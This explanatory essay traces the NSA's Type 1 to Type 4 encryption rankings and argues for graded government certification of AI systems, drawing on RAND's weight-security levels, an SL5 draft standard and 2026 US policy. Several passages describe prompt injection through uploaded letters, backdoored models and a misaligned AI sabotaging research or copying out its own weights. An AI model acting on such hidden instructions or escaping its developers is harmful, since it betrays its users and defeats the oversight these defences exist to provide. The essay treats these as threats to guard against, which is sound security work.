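# The NSA's Type 1 to Type 4 ranking of encryption products and the case for graded certification of AI systems

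## How the NSA ranked encryption products from Type 1 to Type 4

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the United States agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. From the 1980s it sorted encryption products into numbered types, according to who had examined a product and what information it could protect. Type 1 products could protect classified information. Type 2 products protected sensitive but unclassified national security information, Type 3 products met ordinary government and commercial standards, and Type 4 products had no government evaluation. The labels are no longer in official use, although the NSA still approves products for classified use. The ranking is a working precedent for certifying AI systems in grades and requiring the highest grade for sensitive deployments. How good a precedent it is depends on what the types graded, which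 is not obvious from the numbering.

An encryption device turns speech, text or data into a form that an eavesdropper cannot read, and a second device at the far end turns it back. Both devices follow the same procedure, called the algorithm, and each holds a key, a secret value that makes the scrambling on their line different from that on every other line using the same algorithm. Classified information is information that the government protects against unauthorized disclosure under an executive order. It has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), and nobody may see it without a clearance for that level or a higher one. Officials use the term "sensitive" for a broad range of unclassified information whose loss could still hurt the national interest, such as a defence contractor's technical data.

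### The four definitions

The *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2010) is one of the security instructions that the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issues to federal departments and their contractors. It defines a Type 1 product as cryptographic equipment, or a part of such equipment, that the NSA has classified or certified for encrypting and decrypting classified and sensitive national security information "when appropriately keyed". The product's makers follow the NSA's established processes and use algorithms the NSA has approved. Type 1 products are meant for "systems requiring the most stringent protection mechanisms".

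As with Type 1, the NSA certifies Type 2 products, its processes govern their development, and it approves their algorithms. But Type 2 products are for sensitive national security information and for systems that need more protection than the best commercial practice offers, including systems that hold unclassified national security information.

Type 3 products are unclassified and protect sensitive but unclassified government or commercial information. Their makers follow commercial standards rather than the NSA's. To qualify, a product must either contain algorithms or modules approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency, or pass an evaluation by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a government programme for testing commercial security products. Type 4 covers the remaining commercial products, which neither the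 NSA nor NIST certifies for any government use.

| Type | Who evaluated it | Whose algorithms it used | What it could protect | Level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The NSA | NSA-approved | Classified and sensitive national security information | The most stringent |
| 2 | The NSA | NSA-approved | Sensitive national security information, but not classified information | Beyond best commercial practice |
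| 3 | NIST (algorithms or modules) or NIAP (whole products) | Usually NIST-approved | Unclassified sensitive government or commercial information | Standard commercial practice |
| 4 | Nobody, for government purposes | The vendor's own, or ones that NIST had registered or published | No government information, so far as any certificate went | Whatever the vendor's practice was |

Type 2 products came from the NSA by the same processes as Type 1 products and differed mainly in the information they could carry. The ranking is often shortened to "Type 1 was government and everything below it was commercial", which is therefore wrong about Type 2. It is not quite right about Type 3 either, because by 2010 one of the two routes to Type 3 went through NIAP, a programme run by the NSA. NIST and the NSA founded NIAP together, but the NSA has run it since NIST left in 2007, as CNSS (2015) records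 in the next edition of the dictionary.

Type 4 meant that nobody had evaluated the product for government use, not that its encryption was weak. CNSS expressly allowed a Type 4 product to contain an algorithm that NIST had published as a federal standard, the same algorithm a Type 3 product might use. If a validated product and an unexamined one use the same published algorithm, and engineers built both correctly, an interceptor faces the same mathematical problem with either. But the buyer of the Type 4 product has no independent reason to think that its engineers built it correctly and that it does not, for example, pick its keys from a short, guessable list.

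Keys also had types. The NSA generated and distributed Type 1 and Type 2 keys, or supervised others who did. A Type 3 key protected unclassified sensitive information, "even if used in a Type 1 or Type 2 product", and a Type 4 key had no government endorsement or oversight. A product's type therefore set only the highest level of information it could protect, and a Type 1 device was limited to unclassified traffic while it held a Type 3 key.

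### The 1984 programme and the secure telephone

In the early 1980s a defence contractor that needed to encrypt a classified line had to borrow the equipment from the government, which never had much to lend. NSA's *Telecommunications Protection Bulletin* (1984), a November newsletter for these contractors, announced a "New Way of Doing Business". The change was a response to worry about interception, since most long-distance calls inside the United States travelled by microwave relay or satellite, and anyone with the right receiver and an antenna within range of the beam could listen with little risk of discovery. On 9 October the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, had told his department that contractors could now buy approved equipment directly from authorized vendors and recover the cost through their contracts.

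That created customers for encryption products, and the NSA set up the Commercial COMSEC Endorsement Program to supply them (COMSEC is short for communications security). An endorsement was the NSA's statement that a product met its security requirements for a stated use. The agency would provide standard cryptographic designs and techniques, and companies would build them into their own telephones and data equipment and sell the result. The NSA hoped that competition would lower prices and produce systems with security designed in from the start, "not just security add-ons as an afterthought". It expected the first products in 1986.

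The agency already had some practice at this. It was endorsing equipment built around the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public algorithm, for protecting unclassified information related to national security, and had issued seventeen endorsement numbers by November 1984. A product might need only small changes to qualify. A Motorola mobile radio priced at $3,090 or more became part of an endorsed line if the buyer added a $106 DES module to replace Motorola's proprietary algorithm and a $283 lockable enclosure for the electronics. In the later vocabulary, those options moved the radio from something like Type 4 to something like Type 3, though it was the NSA that endorsed it. An endorsement could also cover only part of a product. For one bulk encryptor made by California Microwave, the NSA endorsed the main unit but none of its accessories, and listed the electronic key loader and the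 power supply among the items it had not approved.

The most ambitious item in the bulletin was a secure telephone. The previous model, from 1975, had about 10,000 users, and the NSA now wanted one for widespread use across the country. It would be the size of an ordinary desk set and have good voice quality over a single telephone line. The target price was $2,000, less than the roughly $2,500 expected for low-speed data encryptors on the endorsed DES list. The NSA planned two kinds of terminal that would work with each other. The Type I terminal (the NSA still used Roman numerals) would protect classified conversations at every level, and only government agencies and contractors with classified contracts could have it. The Type II terminal would protect unclassified conversations and be available to the private sector generally.

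The telephone became the STU-III. Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, says the NSA and Motorola developed it in 1985 and 1986, and lists Motorola's SECTEL 1500 as a Type 1 set and its SECTEL 2500 as Type 2. NSA's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992) includes STU-IIIs of both types from each of AT&T, Motorola and General Electric. By then the plan to sell Type 2 products freely had been abandoned, and only the government and its sponsored contractors or entities could buy an endorsed product of either type.

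### What the type meant on a telephone call

Each terminal displayed the authenticated identity of the far end and the highest classification it could handle. The sample display in the 1984 bulletin reads TOP SECRET, National Security Agency, Fort George G. Meade.

Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor has a Type 1 telephone with a key for secret traffic. When she calls the NSA, her display shows that the other end may handle top secret material. Her own telephone may not, so the conversation can go no higher than secret. She then calls a parts supplier who has a Type 2 telephone. The two telephones work together and encrypt the call, so anyone intercepting it should hear nothing useful. But under the NSA's 1992 rules, a Type 2 product operates only with an unclassified key. Her display therefore no longer shows a classified level for the other end, and she has to keep the whole conversation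 unclassified, even though she could discuss secrets with the NSA on the same telephone.

In both calls, the limit is the lower of the two ends' authorized levels, so a better telephone at one end does not raise it. The speaker has to observe the limit herself, because the telephone cannot detect whether she is saying something secret or who else is in the room. The NSA could vouch for the encryption on the line, but it relied on the people at each end to read the display and act on it.

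### What Type 1 certification examined

The algorithm was only one of several things the NSA evaluated when certifying a Type 1 product. The agency also examined how the device functioned and failed, whether it resisted tampering, what electromagnetic emissions it gave off, and how its makers built and delivered it.

The algorithm is judged by whether somebody who collects large amounts of encrypted traffic can work back to the plain text or the key. Some of the NSA's algorithms are themselves classified, and CNSS calls these Suite A. It uses the name Suite B for a set of algorithms that are suitable for both classified and unclassified systems and are meant to let American systems work with those of allies. Because a Suite B algorithm may protect classified information, the choice of algorithm did not by itself settle a product's type.

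Evaluators study hardware failure separately because a device can be secure until a component burns out. An encryption unit that develops a fault and transmits unencrypted speech without warning is worse than no unit at all, since its users keep talking as if it worked. In security fault analysis, evaluators assume that some part of the hardware has failed, work out what the device would then do, and check whether it would still be secure. Designers also build in alarm circuits, which detect faults in the cryptographic logic and can stop transmission.

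In a tampering attack, someone gets hold of the device, opens it and tries to read out the key or alter the circuits before putting it back. The usual defences are enclosures that are hard to open without leaving a trace, and a mechanism for erasing, or "zeroizing", the keys.

Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals as it works, and some of these can carry the plain text from before encryption. An attacker who picks them up from the car park doesn't need to break the cipher. The government calls the study of such signals TEMPEST, and the NSA kept separate lists of equipment and testing services that met its TEMPEST standards.

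Manufacture and distribution come last, and tampering at either stage can undo earlier security work. The evaluators examine one design and a few samples, but the customer receives a different unit months later, after it has passed through a factory and a warehouse. If someone adds a component along the way, the evaluators' findings no longer apply to the customer's telephone.

An attacker needs only one of these routes. A customer would therefore have learned little from a high grade on the algorithm alone, and the NSA had to look at the device as a whole. It could also certify parts. The 1992 list of Type 1 products includes an adapter for connecting encryption equipment to transmission lines and a small module for manufacturers to build into other systems, as well as finished telephones.

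The NSA stated that its endorsement covered only a product's security-related characteristics, and it disclaimed any warranty as to "efficacy or fitness for use". A telephone could be correctly endorsed even if it was awkward to use or unsuited to the office that bought it.

Not every vendor could get an examination. The programme was later renamed the Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program. According to NSA's *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, a web page about the programme, the agency uses its limited resources on the products that show the most promise of giving the government widely available, inexpensive secure communications. Vendors begin by filling in a questionnaire about the product. A good product might have lacked a Type 1 certificate because it failed the examination, because its maker never applied, or because the NSA had no interest in it.

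### How the government controlled devices and keys

The government continued to control how Type 1 products were handled after certifying them. Each was a Controlled Cryptographic Item, meaning unclassified equipment that holders had to account for through a dedicated tracking system, with a named custodian responsible for receiving, storing, transferring and destroying it. Type 2 products had their own control category, Endorsed-for-Unclassified Cryptographic Items.

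All this was workable because the device was separate from its key. A Type 1 product without a key was unclassified. Once somebody loaded a key, the NSA treated the device as classified at the level of that key. A telephone could therefore be shipped and stored as a tracked but unclassified item until its owner set it up for secret or top secret traffic. Many devices also had a cryptographic ignition key, a small removable token that unlocked the secure mode. When the token was removed and locked away, the telephone counted as unkeyed again.

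The NSA supplied the keys for national security traffic or supervised their supply, so it kept some control over equipment that private companies made and sold. A contractor could buy a device from a vendor but could not use it for classified work without keys from the government, and a purchaser who ignored the conditions of use could lose access to the keys. This control probably did as much as the certificate to keep the top grade meaningful.

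### Evaluation, certification and authorization

Putting a certified telephone into use took three separate steps, and people in the field often use the same words for more than one of them. Evaluation is the technical examination of a product or system against stated requirements, in which engineers run a fault analysis and measure emissions. Certification is the formal statement, based on the evaluation, that the product meets the requirements of a named grade. Authorization is a responsible official's decision to let a particular installation operate.

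CNSS blurs the line between evaluation and certification by defining certification as a "comprehensive evaluation" of an information system's safeguards. It distinguishes authorization much more clearly, as a management decision in which a senior official must "explicitly accept the risk" to the organization's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation. Accreditation is an older term for much the same act.

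The three can fail independently. An evaluation may miss a flaw. A certificate may be accurate when issued but out of date once the design changes (the dictionary defines decertification as withdrawing a certificate for cause). An official may put a good telephone in an office with thin walls. The telephone's certificate doesn't cover the walls, so someone with authority over the office has to take responsibility for them.

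### How the labels ended

In the 2010 dictionary that defines the four types, CNSS marked all eight type entries, four for products and four for keys, as "C.F.D.", or candidate for deletion. According to the foreword, CNSS had removed terms marked this way in an earlier edition because nobody had asked to keep them, and anyone who still needed a marked term could resubmit it with a new definition.

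The 2015 edition has no entries for the types, so either nobody resubmitted them or the committee was not persuaded to restore them. It goes from "two-person integrity" straight to "type accreditation", which concerns approving identical copies of a system and is unrelated to the numbered types. CNSS kept some other obsolete terms in that edition, with notes on what had replaced them, but did not do so for the types. The 2022 edition also leaves them out. NIST's *Glossary*, which compiles definitions from many government publications and was last revised in November 2026, now draws on the 2022 edition.

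The 2015 edition defines an "NSA-approved product" as cryptographic equipment, or part of it, that the NSA has classified or certified for encrypting and decrypting classified national security information and sensitive information, "when appropriately keyed". Makers develop it through the NSA's established processes, using NSA-approved algorithms. This is the old Type 1 definition almost word for word, and NIST has carried it as well. The new entry omits the old one's last sentence, about the most stringent protection mechanisms, which had placed Type 1 above the other types.

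CNSS gave no reason for the change, but products were becoming harder to fit into the numbered types. CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) set up a category of NSA-approved equipment that could protect information up to secret, although it contained only unclassified components and algorithms. The controls were lighter than for a Controlled Cryptographic Item. An organization could ship and store an unkeyed unit much as it would a computer or a military radio. It had to report the loss of an unkeyed unit only to its own security authority, but the loss of a keyed unit had to be reported to the NSA's director. By the 2010 definition such a product was arguably Type 1, since the NSA had approved it for classified information, but it could not be used for top secret traffic, which people associated with Type 1.

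CNSS required departments to use each product in line with its own approval letter and operating doctrine, which set out what the product could do and under what conditions. The type numbers could not express these details and no longer had to, because a single digit from one to four adds little to such a letter. By then the NSA was also approving layered combinations of commercial products, rather than single products, for classified data under its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme.

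### Four things a ladder can grade

The types look like one scale, but they mixed several, and a scheme for AI systems would have to pull these apart.

A protection's strength is how powerful an attack it is designed to withstand. A natural measure is what CNSS calls the work factor, an estimate of the effort or time an attacker with given skills and resources would need to overcome the protection. The phrase "the most stringent protection mechanisms" in the Type 1 definition refers to strength.

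Assurance is the grounds for believing that a system does what is claimed of it, and it is separate from strength. A cheap bicycle lock that an independent laboratory has tested to destruction offers high assurance of modest strength. A bank vault that only its builder has inspected may be very strong, but the bank has only the builder's word for it. The dictionary makes the same distinction, noting that engineers usually rate a security mechanism by "strength of service and assurance of the design". Type 3 products differed from Type 4 products mostly in having higher assurance, as the two boxes with the same algorithm show.

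Sensitivity of use is how much harm would follow if the protection failed. It was the main difference between Type 1 and Type 2. It depends on the job and the information involved, so it could change while the product stayed the same. For example, the engineer's telephone went from secret to unclassified use when she dialled a different number.

Dangerous capability is the harm that a system could do, either through its own behaviour or through deliberate misuse. The encryption types did not grade this. The government handled its worry about who else might obtain its best equipment separately, by limiting who could buy it and setting release procedures for foreign governments. Dangerous capability is much harder to set aside for AI models, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. A high score for it calls for guarding the system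 more closely and, unlike a high score for strength or assurance, gives no reason to trust the system more.

The NSA could combine strength, assurance and sensitivity into one number because in its work they tended to rise together. The most sensitive traffic got the strongest protection and the closest examination, and the NSA decided all three. In AI systems, they need not rise together. A small language model that summarizes top secret cables has little dangerous capability, but its use is very sensitive. A frontier model may have far more dangerous capability even when it is only helping a student with chemistry homework. The safeguards on either system may have been tested well or poorly.

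## The case for a government-run ranking of AI systems

A government department that buys an AI system can judge how well the system writes and what it costs. It cannot easily tell whether someone tampered with the model during training, whether an instruction hidden in an incoming email would make the system hand over other people's files, or whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model from its developer's servers. The vendor knows more, but has an obvious interest in reassuring buyers. When buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, they have little reason to pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to supply it. A grade from an examiner they trust would let buyers specify the level of security they want.

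Even well-informed buyers might not buy enough security. In the 2025 policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo points out that an AI company bears only a fraction of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign power hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for wartime, the company's peacetime profits don't change. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. If every supplier has to earn the same grade to win a contract, spending on security no longer puts a company at this disadvantage.

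The argument for having the state rank AI systems, rather than a private laboratory, is that the most dangerous attackers are states. The research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how to prevent the theft of AI models. It listed 38 ways of attacking a developer and asked how feasible each was for different attackers. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Some thought that defences adequate against criminal gangs would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

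An evaluator who works from the public record will therefore tend to underrate the best attackers, and an agency like the NSA, which carries out such attacks itself, should do better. But this supports a government role only for the highest grades. Private evaluators know about as much as anyone about protection against ordinary criminals. The state could also share some of its knowledge with evaluators who have security clearances instead of doing all the grading itself.

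A common grade would also save work. If twenty agencies want the same system, one body could test its security once and share the result, rather than each agency running its own tests. Each agency would still have to decide whether the system suits its own installation, but that is a smaller job. The vendor would face one set of requirements instead of twenty.

Finally, a graded ranking can confine strict requirements to the few uses that need them. Arnold (2025), a political scientist, proposes a similar scheme in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated, intermediate ones would face mandatory safety evaluations and disclosure, and high-risk ones would be subject to government audits of data centres, federal vetting of staff and state secrecy. Arnold would set the thresholds by features of the model, such as its capacity for strategic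 planning.

Arnold's plan would bind developers regardless of who their customers were. A ranking modeled on the NSA's could require much less of them. A company could sell an encryption product to an American bank without the NSA's approval, and needed that approval only if someone wanted to use the product to protect government secrets. The strongest case for ranking AI systems is likewise for setting requirements only for the systems the government uses, leaving everyone else free to buy what they like.

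### One model in three uses

The following scheme, modelled on the NSA's four types, is an illustration that no government has adopted. Suppose a department licenses one language model and runs it in three places. The press office uses it to draft leaflets. The benefits office uses it to summarize claimants' files. An intelligence unit uses it to sort incoming classified reports by subject and urgency and send each one to the right analysts.

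| Tier | Example of use | Who evaluates | What the evaluators would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Drafting public text | Nobody, for government purposes | Nothing beyond the ordinary rules for buying software |
| 3 | Summarizing personal records | An accredited private laboratory | Separation of one person's data from another's, access records, resistance to hidden instructions |
| 2 | Planning military supply routes from sensitive but unclassified data | Government evaluators | Everything in Tier 3, plus checks on the origin of the model and software, and attacks by government testers |
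| 1 | Sorting classified reports | Government evaluators | Everything in Tier 2, plus an isolated network, cleared staff, analysis of failures, and approval of every update |

The press office doesn't need a graded AI system, because its material is about to become public and an official reads each leaflet before it goes out. A mistake might embarrass the department, but it wouldn't expose any secrets.

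In the benefits office, the system might reveal one claimant's details in a summary about another. A claimant might also upload a letter containing hidden instructions for the model to recommend approval. The laboratory would repeatedly try to cause both failures and check that the office keeps a record of who looked at which file.

For the classified reports, the evaluators would start by assuming that the model makes mistakes. Suppose it treats a top secret report as secret and sends it to an analyst without the right clearance. A badly designed system would deliver the report. A better one has a separate, much simpler program that compares the report's marking with the analyst's clearance and blocks the delivery, so the mistake only causes a delay. Evaluators can examine that program thoroughly without having to predict everything the model might do. The NSA's engineers reasoned similarly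 in their fault analysis of encryption devices.

All three offices use the same model, so the tiers apply to the deployed systems, each of which includes the model and the software, data, hardware, permissions and people around it. Without tiers, the department would have to choose a single standard, which would either be so strict that it put the leaflets on an isolated network or so lax that it exposed the classified reports.

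The scheme grades sensitivity, strength and assurance together, as the NSA's types did, but it leaves out dangerous capability. If the model were very good at breaking into computers, thieves would want it just as much even if the department used it only to write leaflets. The developer's protections against theft would need a separate grade, and RAND has a scale for that.

### RAND's five security levels

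A model's weights are the numbers a developer gets by training it. They are the expensive part of an AI system, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the most capable attacker a developer can probably stop from stealing the weights. It assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it prevents. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

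SL1 stops amateurs, and also more experienced hackers who send the same crude attack to everyone. A company can reach SL1 with commercial security products and ordinary good practices, such as multifactor login, regular software updates and a rule that employees can open only the files they need.

SL2 stops most professional hackers who look for easy opportunities and make only a moderate effort. A company at this level keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them in transit, guards its data centres and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not address dishonest employees, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for such a company.

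SL3 adds insiders, criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and industrial spies to the attackers a company must defend against. The company tracks every copy of the weights centrally. Even authorized staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. Outside experts with access to the design and the code try to break in. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that a single failure doesn't lose the weights.

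SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of the world's leading intelligence agencies. The top states can mount more than a hundred of these a year. At critical points, the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware. It physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and its answers take up very little space. At one megabyte a second, a written answer would still leave almost instantly, but copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days. RAND also calls for four independent layers of security and for confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while the model is running.

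SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. The weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when customers are using the model. Everyone who enters is supervised. The protection has eight independent layers and matches what the government requires for its most tightly held top secret material. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

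These levels grade only protection against theft. RAND left out attacks that corrupt a model's training data and misuse by customers who have legitimate access. A model whose developer has reached SL5 could still invent facts or obey an instruction hidden in a document. The scale also doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can download, since there is nothing left to steal. Such a model might still be a good choice for sorting classified reports on an isolated government network. In the terms used for the NSA's types, RAND's levels measure the strength of one protection. They come with no certificate, and RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

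Nobody publishes an official list of AI companies' security levels. In the undated talk *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on the top level, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. Buyers who want to know a particular company's level have to rely on what the company tells them.

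RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since proposed extending the scale, with five matching levels for protecting the techniques and know-how behind a model. These insights are harder to guard than weights because an engineer can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

### Who would build and check SL5

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, wants the US government to lead a national effort over two to three years to prepare the tools for SL5, so that the country could raise its security quickly if an AI system turned out to be strategically vital. He does not ask companies to move to SL5 at once. Government researchers would develop tamper-resistant hardware and better methods of checking code. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed employee credentials.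 Small pilot data centres would come first, followed by full-scale ones that the government would own, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The proposal supports the case for a state role, since commercial testers could not lawfully or practically reproduce much of what Nevo wants the state to supply. But Nevo mostly wants expertise, attackers and buildings, which the government could provide without issuing grades.

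A first standard for SL5 came from outside government. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force in March 2026, after consulting government specialists and security staff from frontier developers. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

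The draft shows how inconvenient the top grade could be. The whole development network would have no outside connections. Within it, the weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves, each in a single building, and larger transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. The drafters concede that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites, which developers do now. They also found that current commercial AI chips don't meet their requirements, partly because the chips' makers don't try to defend the hardware against physical attacks.

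The draft borrows heavily from government practice, including the construction rules for rooms where officials handle top secret intelligence and the TEMPEST precautions against stray signals. But the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit each facility, and the company's own vetting would replace government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against such an attacker. The NSA never let vendors award themselves Type 1, and the lack of outside approval is the clearest gap that a government-run ranking of AI developers could fill.

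The drafters worry that a misaligned AI, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research as well as copy its own weights out of the building. They treat such a model as a kind of insider and expect many of the defences against insiders to help, but leave measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions.

### The NSA's threshold for dangerous models

Since June 2026 the NSA has again had the job of sorting privately built technology. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, directs several agencies to maintain a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set a threshold on it (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a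 "covered frontier model".

This is close to the reverse of a Type 1 certificate. The NSA gave Type 1 status to devices it had found trustworthy enough to carry secrets, whereas it designates a model as a covered frontier model because the model could help someone break into computers. Suppose one model can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and another can barely write a working program. Only the first is a covered frontier model, but a buyer can't learn from the designation whether it follows instructions, keeps data confidential or has a backdoor. The weaker model might be the better choice for the classified reports.

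The designation also sets a single threshold, with no grades above or below it, and it is not simply a warning to avoid the model. The order tells the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate, because a tool that finds flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers exploit them.

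Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

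The access is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. But the label is not optional, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in a voluntary scheme. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also make those systems a tempting target.

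### Whether the order amounts to licensing

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos's hacking ability had prompted the order, and Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the whole public lost access to both models. They returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

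OpenAI had meanwhile planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, openly. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

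*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that this is licensing. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government had shown it could take a company's best products off the market, and that the next company to launch a frontier model did as officials asked. His think tank is on the left, but the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, agrees. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

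On the other hand, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export control law, not under the new framework, which did not yet exist. OpenAI complied with a request. The government had not refused any developer permission under the order. Two cases in one month are good evidence that the government could control the release of these particular models, but weaker evidence of a lasting system. A company planning its next launch would still be unwise to ignore them.

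Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not have imposed mandatory licensing, because it cites no statute authorizing such a requirement, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. Mark and Scher (2025) reached a similar view in *Governing AI R&D* before the order. They expect courts to allow a government approval system for AI models, but only if Congress first passes a law creating it, since courts want clear authorization when an agency claims power over a question of major importance. They also worry that the normal federal rulemaking process is too slow for AI.

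A ranking tied to government purchases would largely avoid this difficulty. The government can decide what to put on its own classified networks without a licensing law, just as it could require Type 1 telephones without one.

The critics' complaints are also an argument for a written ranking. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions against single companies without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. But it notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. A ranking with published criteria and a right of appeal would meet many of these objections.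 It would not help much if the officials who ran it wanted to punish a company, since they could still fail its system or delay the examination.

### The secret framework

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August 2026, but it has not published it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that on 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies to make them release the framework, its legal authority and the names of the companies taking part. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

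In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that outsiders cannot learn what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and courts can later examine the records. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

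Hickok acknowledges the main reason for keeping the benchmark classified. Adversaries who studied it could work out which kinds of attack the American government can detect and which it would miss. A secret test is also harder for developers to train towards, so its scores mean more.

These are good reasons for hiding the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold. They don't justify hiding the list of participants, the legal authority or the procedure for challenging a decision. The NSA classified some of its encryption algorithms, but it published catalogues of the products it had endorsed and the conditions for using them. A buyer could not inspect everything behind a Type 1 certificate but could at least find out which products had one. Without that much openness, a grade cannot inform buyers as its supporters want.

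### Grades in the defence budget law

The nearest thing to a graded scheme in American law is Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, which Congress enacted in December 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make its contractors follow it. The framework must cover insiders, corrupted training data, tampering and theft, with protection in proportion to the damage that theft or tampering could do. Under the heading "Security levels", the section calls for the strictest requirements to give protection similar to that of national security systems, the class of government computers that includes classified ones.

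This is a graded scale, and its top level roughly matches Type 1. Congress also told the Pentagon to build on its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a graded programme for defence contractors that handle sensitive data. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* expects the effect to be large because the Pentagon buys so much. A company that wants the contracts will have to meet the requirements, whether or not anyone regulates its other customers.

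The section leaves the number of levels and their content to the Pentagon, which must weigh the security gained against the downside of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect the Pentagon will favor speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

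Another provision, section 1533, requires a Pentagon team to set assessment levels for AI models according to "ultimate use case-based risk", or how much harm could follow from their final use. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements among the framework's other contents. So Congress has ordered one scale for how well contractors guard a system and another for how risky its use is. The NSA's types combined the two in a single number, and keeping them separate is probably wise.

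The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess the major systems it uses. By then developers will have replaced most of today's models. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which could exclude some of the most sensitive ones. If 40 analysts relied on the report-sorting system in the illustration, the Pentagon would have no clear duty to assess it. Basumallik and colleagues criticize the cut-off because some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

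Bills now before Congress would go further in controlling models but not in grading them. Transformer surveyed them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Both would let officials block dangerous models and, as Transformer describes them, focus on whether a model is too dangerous to release. Neither would determine which of several permitted systems a department could trust with its secrets.

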